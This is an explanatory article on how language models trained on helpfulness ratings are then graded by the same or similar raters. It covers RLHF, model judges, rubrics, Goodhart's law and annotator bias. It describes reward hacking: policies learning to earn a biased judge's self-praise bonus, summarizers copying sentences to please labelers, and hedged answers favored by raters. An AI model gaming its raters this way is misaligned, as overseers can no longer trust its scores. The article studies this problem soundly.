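# Helpfulness ratings as both training signal and test: how evaluations of language models become circular

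## How helpfulness ratings train a model and then grade it

Helpfulness ratings are judgments of how well a language model's response meets the user's request. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT train the model to produce responses that earn good ratings, then publish ratings of the trained model as evidence that the training worked. A higher rating may therefore mean that the model has become more useful, better at pleasing raters, or both.

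Developers rely on ratings because most requests have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run tests on a piece of code, but it cannot check a short story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. When contractors sorted a sample of requests from OpenAI's customers, about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. For writing and brainstorming, the practical way to find out which of two responses is better is to have a rater compare them. The rater can be a paid labeler, a user of the product or another model.

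InstructGPT is far behind current systems, but its makers documented every stage, and the method is still in use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; September 2026 edition) treats it as one of the canonical recipes. Developers now use preference training alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. According to Lambert, preferences mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

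### The training loop

The loop goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more reward. This can take thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch it all would be too expensive. Instead, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The researchers fitted a second model to those choices and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

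For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. OpenAI made a starting model by training GPT-3, its general language model at the time, to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same request. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 requests in this dataset yielded many more comparisons.

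Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They tried marks out of ten, which look simpler than rankings, but two good labelers would often use the scale differently. Marks also drifted during training, because labelers adjusted to the changing output of the policy (the usual name for the language model in training).

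The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that takes a request and a response and returns a single number. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The formula that ties scores to choices is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices the labelers made. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley-Terry model, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

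Only the difference between two responses' scores affects the reward model's prediction. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, which they set at the average score of the labelers' own example answers. The scores therefore predict which response a labeler will prefer, but they don't measure usefulness in any unit. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as two of those labelers agreed with each other (72.6%).

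Then the policy trains against the score. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. No person rates anything at this stage. The quantity to maximize also contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r(response) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The log term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so a response that the policy has made a thousand times more probable than it was at the start loses about 0.14 points.

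The penalty keeps the policy's output varied. It also keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was fitted on, since its scores mean little on other kinds. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for cheerful story continuations, using an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, it wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Too strong a penalty also gives poor results. In the InstructGPT experiments, human ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02.

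A developer can also use the score without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from an unchanged model, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. Setting n to 1 gives the ordinary model, and a larger n selects more strongly for a high score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts word overlap with a human-written summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of human approval. This favors ratings over ROUGE, the measure they replaced, though selecting strongly enough for a reward model's score also eventually makes responses worse.

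In the last step, developers report the results, usually as a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the new model's response to a baseline's. A win rate of 50% means parity. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with helpful examples in its prompt in 71 ± 4%. By the formula above, a win rate of 85% on a single pair of responses corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points of reward. The training signal and the headline result can therefore both be expressed as the probability that a rater prefers one response to another.

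### Model judges and rubrics

Human comparisons are expensive. The summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeler hours. A model judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare responses, is much cheaper. *Autorubric* (2026) puts the cost of judging for a small training run of 50 steps at about $12.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats for a language model acting as a judge. The judge can score one response, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It can pick the better of two responses. Or it can compare a response with a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. All three can replace the human rater in the final test and the reward model in training. In one of the setups in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025),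 the reward is the judge's score from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A rubric gives the judge more to go on. It is a written list of weighted criteria for one particular request, and the judge decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. The score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. On a rubric with one criterion of each type, a response that misses only the important one scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Other language models wrote the study's rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 items in each. Policies did even better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of a weighted sum.

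The test can use the same instrument as the training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that a rubric score can serve as both an evaluation metric and a training reward. Gunjal and colleagues used the same model, gpt-4o-mini, to assign the training rewards and to judge the finished policies. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has a similar setup, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge in training and GPT-4.1 as the judge in the test.

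It is hard to tell from such results how much of a gain comes from matching the judge's preferences. Compared with training on direct marks, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, where a judge applies rubrics that physicians wrote, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. The second gain does not depend on a judge's opinion of quality, so something besides the match to a judge's preferences improved. But the two tests cover different subjects and used different training data, so the difference between the gains is not an estimate of bias.

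*Autorubric* attempts a more direct check. Training raised the number of responses with a perfect rubric score from 21 to 30 out of 81. A second judge from another company then graded responses from the model before and after training, and it also favored the trained model. However, the check used newly generated responses as well as a new judge, so it could not isolate the judge's effect, and the researchers call it inconclusive.

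Some evidence also suggests that a judge's usefulness for training is separate from its accuracy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer rating scales often improved training results without consistently making the judge's verdicts more accurate.

### Where ratings enter InstructGPT

Ratings enter the InstructGPT pipeline at three points. The most obvious is the reward model's training data, which consists entirely of the contractors' rankings.

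Helpfulness ratings also influence, less visibly, which version of a model researchers choose. Ouyang and colleagues selected their final imitation-trained models by reward-model score because it predicted human preferences better than the standard measure of fit to the example answers. That measure got worse after one pass through the data, while the reward-model score and the human ratings kept rising, so the researchers trained for 16 passes. They also used the score to pick checkpoints (versions saved at different moments of training) for two competing models, built from the public task collections FLAN and T0. To choose the examples placed in front of GPT-3's prompts, two of the researchers each spent an hour writing candidates, and the team used the one with the highest score.

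"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" does not report choosing the final InstructGPT policies in this way. The selection it describes mostly concerns the baselines, and any distortion of the published comparison probably favored them.

Third, the main metric was labeler preference, and the same team of contractors produced the training comparisons and carried out the main evaluations, including the one behind the 85% figure. Some features of the test made it more independent of the training. The test requests came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A separate group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Labelers also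 checked for made-up facts, a narrower question than which response they liked. On tasks where the response should use only information from the request, they found made-up facts in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's.

So the whole 85% is unlikely to be an artifact. But we can't tell from the figure how much of the preference comes from usefulness and how much from features that this group of people happened to reward under these instructions.

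### An early warning

Three years before InstructGPT, Ziegler and colleagues found a case where labelers' preferences diverged from the quality of the text. They trained a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 choices by labelers from the company Scale AI. In the final test, the labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. If those preferences reflected quality, a fairly small language model was far better than people at summarizing.

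The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The same labelers preferred an untrained baseline, which reproduces the first three sentences of the text, to the human summaries on 97% of posts and 89% of articles. They also preferred the baseline to the trained model.

Copied sentences do have the merit of usually being true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had learned to imitate human summaries. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, so their preference partly reflected those instructions.

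Ziegler and colleagues did not think this could explain why copied sentences beat summaries written by people. They concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They suggested that labelers may have looked mainly for copying because it is very easy to check, which would let them work quickly. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the low agreement in their data, where labelers and researchers chose the same summary out of four less than half the time (guessing would give 25%).

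The win rate could not have revealed the problem, because the people who judged the outputs came from the same pool and followed the same instructions as those who had trained the model. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". A good result shows that the model has fitted the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what anyone cares about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how the labelers work. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples of the output so that readers could judge for themselves.

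In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the labeling. They collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality control easier, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and gave them regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). These measures addressed differences between what labelers and researchers want, but not quirks that both groups share or that the instructions introduce.

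InstructGPT, which adopted this close supervision, provides a likely example. Ouyang and colleagues had told their labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher as a result. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

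## What makes an evaluation circular

An evaluation is circular when its rater and the training signal share a bias that can raise the score without making the model more helpful. InstructGPT's hedged answer about the pumpkin is a likely example. If the labelers who rewarded hedging in training also grade the finished model, hedging raises its score whether or not it helps anyone. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on a model that looks for anomalies in medical images, uses the term in the same way: when the same judge is used for training and testing, part of the reported improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy that judge.

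A circular evaluation can still give the right answer, because the preferences shared by the training and test ratings may have had little effect in a particular case. But nobody can tell from the score how much effect they had. The definition assumes that helpfulness is more than a good rating, which some people dispute.

### How much the raters share

The overlap is closest when a developer reports the same scores used for selection. For example, a developer might draw 16 responses, keep the one with the highest reward-model score and publish that score, or try 20 checkpoints on a test and publish the best result. Any luck in the scores helps decide which response or checkpoint is selected, and is then included in the published result.

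More often, the same rater scores new responses. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a language model judged responses against rubrics to supply the training reward, and the researchers used the same judge on held-out rubric examples. Scores rose on both the training and held-out examples. This is good evidence that the trained model had learned something general, but that could include a habit that this judge scores highly wherever it appears. The researchers had not yet compared the judge with people or with other judges, and they do not treat its reliability as settled.

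A test rater who differs from the training rater may still have the same tastes. Two labelers may have read the same instructions, or two model judges may have learned from similar data. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists related judges as a risk because one bias can improve both the policy's reward and its reported score. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), on the automatic evaluation of written reports, points out that such overlap can arise by accident, through a shared underlying model or merely a similar prompt.

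Training and test overlap least when their raters share only the question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers trained a model with a rubric, then gave its answers to two judges from other model families. The judges saw the question and a reference answer but not the rubric, and rated each response from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and relevance. The researchers conclude that a policy could not have produced the gain by replaying the training signal. That seems right for the rubric's particular demands, but judges with and without the rubric could all favor answers that sound thorough. The reference answer gives some protection against this.

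Whether asking the same question in training and testing makes a test circular depends on the question. If raters have ten seconds to choose the answer they prefer, they will reward whatever looks good at a glance, whoever they are. If they run a piece of code and report whether it works, a policy has little to exploit. *MedAD-R1* used a different question and different judges for testing. In training, a medical model checked the reasoning against the image and supplied the reward. In testing, three general-purpose models checked whether the reasoning led logically to the stated conclusion.

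### From a better rating to a more helpful model

Developers who publish a win rate as evidence of helpfulness rely on three premises:

1. Raters score the trained model's responses higher than the baseline's.
2. Among ordinary responses, the more helpful ones tend to get higher ratings.
3. Training did not raise the ratings by some route other than helpfulness.

The win rate establishes the first premise. There is usually some evidence for the second from before training, such as the agreement between labelers and researchers in the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. Neither kind of evidence is relevant to the third premise, which is the one that training can make false. Reinforcement learning reinforces a response that scored well because it was long just as it does one that scored well because it was useful.

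A rise in ratings is evidence that a model became more helpful only to the extent that the rise would have been less likely otherwise. Suppose a developer changes a model in a way that has nothing to do with ratings, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the change made it more helpful. Suppose also that ratings rise 90% of the time when the model has become more helpful, and 10% of the time, by chance, when it has not. A rise is then nine times as likely with an improvement as without one, so after seeing it the developer should be 90% confident that the model improved.

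Now suppose the developer trained the model on ratings from the same raters. The ratings rise 99% of the time if helpfulness improved, but also 60% of the time if it did not, because the model had other ways to please the raters. A rise is now only 1.65 times as likely if helpfulness improved as if it did not, so seeing one raises the developer's estimate of the probability of improvement from 50% to 62%.

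So the gain is still evidence, though much weaker, as long as a real improvement makes a rise in ratings more likely. This will normally be true, since being more helpful is one way to please a rater. A failure to rise is more informative, which makes a circular test better at exposing failed training than at confirming success. On the same numbers, ratings fail to rise 1% of the time with an improvement and 40% of the time without one, so a failure to rise should lower the developer's confidence in the improvement from 50% to about 2%.

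### A rating as a sum

To say anything about the size of the distortion, it helps to split a rating into parts:

rating = helpfulness + bias + noise

Bias here means a rater's consistent tendency to favor features other than helpfulness. Noise is one-off error, for example from a labeler's lapse of attention or randomness in a model judge's output.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use the same decomposition in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they write a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise. They say reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while the true reward stays flat or falls. This is narrower than circularity. If half of a reported gain is helpfulness and half is bias, the true reward rose, so there is no hacking in their sense, but the reported gain is still twice the true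 gain.

Nobody can observe the true reward, so Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own. One judge scored responses against a rubric. A second judge looked for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found the feature. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy learned to earn the bonus while the rubric score leveled off or fell. The rubric score, which the researchers call "unbiased", excludes the bonus but still includes any natural bias of the language model that produced it, Qwen3.5-27B.

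In one of Wang and colleagues' results, the raters used in training and testing were different but seem to have favored similar responses. Training on instruction-following data with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on IFBench, a test of verifiable instructions, from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses in pairs, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, the original model 10.3 and the model trained without the bonus 8.5. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that Arena-Hard's judge happens to favor some of the habits their models picked up in training, though the differences on that test are small.

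### A worked illustration

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes many responses to a request, and their helpfulness has a variance of 1. The rater's bias and the noise each have a variance of 0.5. Half of the bias is a liking that other raters share, and the other half is peculiar to this rater. All the parts are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero.

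A developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest rating. The variances of independent parts add up, so ratings have a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The remaining ingredient is how far the best of 16 draws stands above the average. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, which for the largest of 16 standard normal draws becomes

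16 × ∫ x Φ(x)^15 φ(x) dx ≈ 1.77

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The formula adds up the cases where one draw lands at x and the other fifteen land below it. It includes a factor of 16 because any of the draws may be the winner. The winning response therefore has an expected rating of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

To find how much of this is helpfulness, take a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how far a policy can push a reward model's score before quality suffers. If the true value and the error are independent and normal, the expected true value is the measured value times

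(variance of the true value) / (variance of the true value + variance of the error)

A response can win because it is helpful, because it suits the rater's taste (bias) or because it is lucky (noise), and each contributes in proportion to its variance. Helpfulness has half the total variance, so it accounts for half of the 2.50, or 1.25. Bias and noise each have a quarter, so each accounts for about 0.62.

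What the developer reports depends on who scores the winner:

- With the selecting scores reused, everything counts, and the gain is 2.50.
- If the same rater scores the response again, the lucky noise does not repeat and the new noise averages zero. Helpfulness and bias remain, which gives 1.25 + 0.62 = 1.87.
- A new rater shares only half of the bias, or 0.31. The new rater's private tastes played no part in choosing the response, so on average they add nothing, and the gain is 1.25 + 0.31 = 1.56.

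The response is the same in each case, and so is its helpfulness. Varying the shared part of the bias moves the new rater's result between two limits:

| Who scores the chosen response | Measured gain | Part that is helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The selecting scores, reused | 2.50 | 50% |
| The same rater, scoring again | 1.87 | 67% |
| A new rater who shares all of the bias | 1.87 | 67% |
| A new rater who shares three quarters | 1.72 | 73% |
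| A new rater who shares half | 1.56 | 80% |
| A new rater who shares a quarter | 1.41 | 89% |
| A new rater who shares none | 1.25 | 100% |

Agreement between raters is hard to interpret because a new rater may share the old rater's biases. Suppose the first rater had no bias, only noise. The same rater scoring again and a new rater would both find a gain of 1.44, all of it helpfulness. If the first rater had the original bias and the new rater shared all of it, both would find a gain of 1.87, a third of it bias. A drop in the score after a change of rater is a sign of bias, but the absence of a drop does not rule bias out. Separate labelers liked InstructGPT about as much as the original team did, which could mean either that the original team was unbiased or that the separate labelers shared its bias.

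A new rater can also underestimate the real gain. One who dislikes the shared feature as much as the first rater likes it would measure a gain of 1.25 − 0.31 = 0.94.

Collecting more ratings from the same rater improves the selection but doesn't fix the test. With enough ratings to average out the noise, the developer picks a response that is 1.44 better in helpfulness instead of 1.25, but the rater would score the gain at 2.16, one and a half times its real size. Drawing more responses doesn't change the ratio of the measured gain to the real one. With two draws instead of 16, and without the extra ratings, the reused scores show a gain of 0.80 while helpfulness rises by 0.40.

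The assumption that bias and helpfulness are independent is probably the least realistic one. Wang and colleagues measured how often a feature occurred with task success early in training. On the instruction-following data, the favored words were slightly more common in successful responses than in failed ones, and hacking began at about step 116. With self-praise, which was more common in failed responses, hacking began only at about step 478. Features that accompany good work are easier for a policy to find. In the illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between bias and helpfulness would increase the real gain to 1.45, but the same rater scoring again would report 2.37. The overstatement would grow from 0.62 to 0.92.

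### Leaked questions, Goodhart's law and invalid ratings

People often confuse circularity with other evaluation faults that need different remedies. The simplest to distinguish is contamination, where test questions or their answers leak into the training data. A contaminated model may do well because it has seen the answers, and testing it on new questions solves the problem. New questions don't remove circularity, because the model can still use habits it learned for pleasing the rater. The policies in InstructGPT and *Rubric-Grounded RL* could both do this, even though InstructGPT's test requests and the held-out examples in *Rubric-Grounded RL* were all new.

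Goodhart's law is more closely related. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace it to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) quotes the best-known version, Strathern's from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

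Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies them to reward models:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as in the illustration. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers may be better over the range of lengths in the reward model's training data, but not beyond it.
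- Causal: the feature and the quality have a common cause. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.
- Adversarial: an agent with other goals works on the measure deliberately. The researchers behind the 2022 study thought their models too weak for this, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

Goodhart's law describes how optimizing a measure can weaken its link to a goal, while circularity comes from using that measure afterwards as evidence. A developer could train a policy on ratings until it got worse, then discover this by counting the tasks it completed. That would be a Goodhart effect without a circular evaluation. An evaluation can also be circular without a Goodhart effect. If a policy had no way to exploit the rater's bias, training on the ratings might improve only helpfulness. A test with the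 same rater would still be circular, because the result would look much the same if the higher ratings had come from exploiting the bias.

The illustration shows only a mild form of Goodhart's law. With normal distributions, more selection always increases helpfulness, though by less than the rating suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a worse pattern, in which the training score kept rising while the score from a separate reward model, used as the ground truth, rose at first and then fell. Training past that turning point is called overoptimization, and the researchers attribute it mainly to the extremal mechanism. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "Goodharting" only for this pattern of improvement followed by decline, so the illustration contains no Goodharting by that definition.

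It also matters whether a rater's errors have heavy tails, meaning that an enormous error occurs now and then. If they do, the top-rated response out of a great many probably ranks first because of one huge error, and it may be no more helpful than most. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law and have heavier tails than the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases. A higher rating at the top would then be evidence against helpfulness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that, with heavy-tailed errors, heavy optimization can leave a policy no better than it was at the start, even with the KL penalty. Ratings from 1 to 10 can't have heavy tails because they stop at 10, but a reward model's scores have no such limit. Correlation between goal and error seems to matter less. Majka and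 El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the two are independent and found that this did not change the nature of the effect when both had light tails.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, also separates circularity from contamination and from Goodhart's law, but he defines circularity more broadly. He argues that Goodhart's law assumes a stable target that the measure fails to track. In his account, a field that relies on a benchmark gradually redefines the capability as whatever the benchmark detects, so the target moves. With ratings, developers would come to understand helpfulness as the quality that raters reward. The narrower kind of circularity does not require this change, because a developer can have a clear and fixed idea of helpfulness and still test for it with a compromised rater.

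Finally, a rating may be invalid before anyone trains on it, because a labeler may choose a response that only appears to do what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* distinguishes this problem from the errors it measures. Its example comes from early work on human feedback, where a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A clearer example is a baseline that copied opening sentences, which Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred to human-written summaries. The baseline wasn't trained on ratings, so circularity can't explain its success.

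Training on helpfulness ratings makes their errors harder to find. Before training, a rater's odd tastes may favor each model's responses about equally often, so much of the error cancels out when the models are compared. Training makes one model systematically better at whatever the rater likes, and the same rater then counts this as improvement when testing it.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

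Neuroscientists had a similar problem with brain scans. A scanner records activity in roughly 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually select the interesting ones for closer study. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against "double dipping", which is using the same data to select voxels and to test the effect in them. They checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They did not think that all of these papers were wrong in their main claims, since the distortion might be small or might not affect the central result.

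They showed how large it can be with a real experiment. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all of the data to select voxels that responded differently between conditions. They then split the data in half, trained a simple program on one half to recognize brain patterns, and tested it on the other. The program seemed to identify both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The results were equally good when the researchers put random numbers through the same analysis.

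They then selected the voxels without using the test data. Accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers, and also for the task on the real data. Accuracy for the kind of object in the real data fell only to about 75%, still well above chance. The circular analysis had given high scores to both a real effect and a spurious one, and the two could not be told apart from those scores.

The same trial with random numbers can be applied to the illustration. Suppose the 16 responses do not differ in helpfulness, and keep the bias and noise as they were. The measured gain is now 1.77 with the reused scores, 0.88 when the same rater scores again, and 0.44 with a new rater who shares half of the bias, although the real gain is zero. When helpfulness did vary, the figures were 2.50, 1.87 and 1.56, so a large gain is still evidence of a real improvement. But to interpret a reported gain this way, a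 developer would need to know how large a gain bias and noise can produce by themselves, which is usually unknown for real raters.

The neuroscientists' remedy is independent data, meaning data with independent noise. Both sets can come from the same people in the same scanner. Real effects show up in both sets, but the same noise does not. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compare this to asking for an independent expert opinion, where two experts may give the same advice as long as each reached it separately.

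For ratings, this remedy only reduces the measured gain in the original illustration from 2.50 to 1.87, because a rater's taste shows up in the second set of scores just as a real effect would. A second round of scoring is a fair test of whether this rater prefers the new responses, but it is not an independent test of whether they are more helpful, since the same bias affects both rounds.

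## The same human raters in training and in testing

A developer who hires new people to grade a trained model removes any advantage the model gained by learning the tastes of particular labelers. The size of that advantage depends on how much the model can learn about individuals. A reward model's input does not identify the labeler who made each choice, so the model learns something like an average of its labelers' choices, weighted by how much each one labeled. If one labeler likes bulleted lists and another dislikes them, their preferences roughly cancel out. A preference remains in the average if most labelers share it, or if a few who did much of the labeling do.

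Some habits come from how labelers interpret their instructions. Labelers told to reward truthful answers must still decide whether a vague answer is truthful. Other habits are shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their labelers looked for copied sentences because copying is quick to check. Still others are matters of taste, such as liking a chatty tone. Having several people label each comparison would expose some of these habits, but to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

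### Models that learn their annotators

The clearest evidence that a model can learn its annotators instead of its task predates InstructGPT. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which paid annotators wrote the examples. OpenBookQA has 5,457 multiple-choice science questions from 84 annotators, and CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge from 132. MNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, has 402,517 examples from 380 annotators. In all three, a small number of annotators wrote most of the examples.

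The researchers trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, on each dataset. When the input also identified each example's writer, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though that gain could be chance (p = 0.12). BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, it identified the five most productive annotators with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means no misses and no false identifications. On MNLI, its scores were below 0.5.

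Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples from annotators who had written none of its training data. They set aside all the examples by five less productive annotators, trained on the rest, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. They did this for five such groups in each dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for every group, by 12 to 23 percentage points. It was lower for two of the five groups on CommonsenseQA, by at most 10 points, and for three of the five on MNLI, by at most 5 points. The OpenBookQA test sets contained only about 45 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are noisy.

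New annotators might have written harder questions. To check, the researchers held out each of the five most productive annotators in turn, then moved between 10% and 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were just hard, this should have barely helped. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had done worse because it was unfamiliar with the writer. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which is much larger and less dominated by a few annotators. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets.

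A model can learn less from ratings than from written questions, since a labeler who picks a response writes nothing. But InstructGPT's contractors also wrote the example answers that the starting model learned to imitate. The policy could have picked up their writing style, which the same people might then have liked when they graded its responses.

### InstructGPT's separate labelers

Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by hiring a second set of labelers, through the same two companies (Upwork and Scale AI), who supplied no training data. These labelers also did not take the screening test, which had selected the training labelers partly for their agreement with the researchers (the soft cutoff was about 75% agreement on rankings). They still strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate as the training labelers.

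The researchers also tested how well reward models predict the choices of labelers they were not trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, leaving each group out once. The models predicted the choices of the left-out labelers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about seven eighths as large for new labelers (19.6 points) as for familiar ones (22.4 points).

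These results are good evidence that InstructGPT was not heavily fitted to individual labelers. Each test covers a weakness of the other. The five-group test used ordinary responses, but training a policy favors responses that score well, which might amplify a small quirk of the reward model. The separate labelers graded the finished policies, so they would have noticed such a problem. The result may not carry over to smaller teams. Leaving out a fifth of about 40 contractors changes the average taste only a little, but a developer with three labelers could not assume the change would be small.

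The separate labelers agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, and the training labelers 72.6 ± 1.5%. The separate labelers are therefore unlikely to have chosen carelessly, but their higher agreement does not show that they were better judges, because they may all have liked the same conspicuous feature of the responses.

Neither test can detect a taste that both groups of labelers shared, and the two groups had a lot in common. Both came from the same labor market and worked for Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore learned some of their own preferences. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%).

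Customers wrote the test requests, and labelers had to guess from each request alone what the customer wanted. If the old labelers rewarded polish when a customer wanted a rough draft to rework, the new labelers would probably make the same mistake.

The changed instructions for the final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, gave some protection. A policy that had learned to seem useful by making things up should have scored lower. But the training and evaluation criteria still overlapped. Labelers could prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were not high. For borderline cases, they were told to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is close to the question behind the training data. The change would also not have exposed InstructGPT's hedging, because a labeler who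 puts truthfulness first may like a hedged answer even more than a labeler who puts helpfulness first would.

### Tastes that many raters share

If hired labelers share tastes with most other people, finding new raters will not help much, wherever they come from. Some evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which paid participants in 35 countries wrote their own requests and rated the responses from 1 to 100. They knew what they had meant to ask, so their ratings cannot be the result of misreading the requests.

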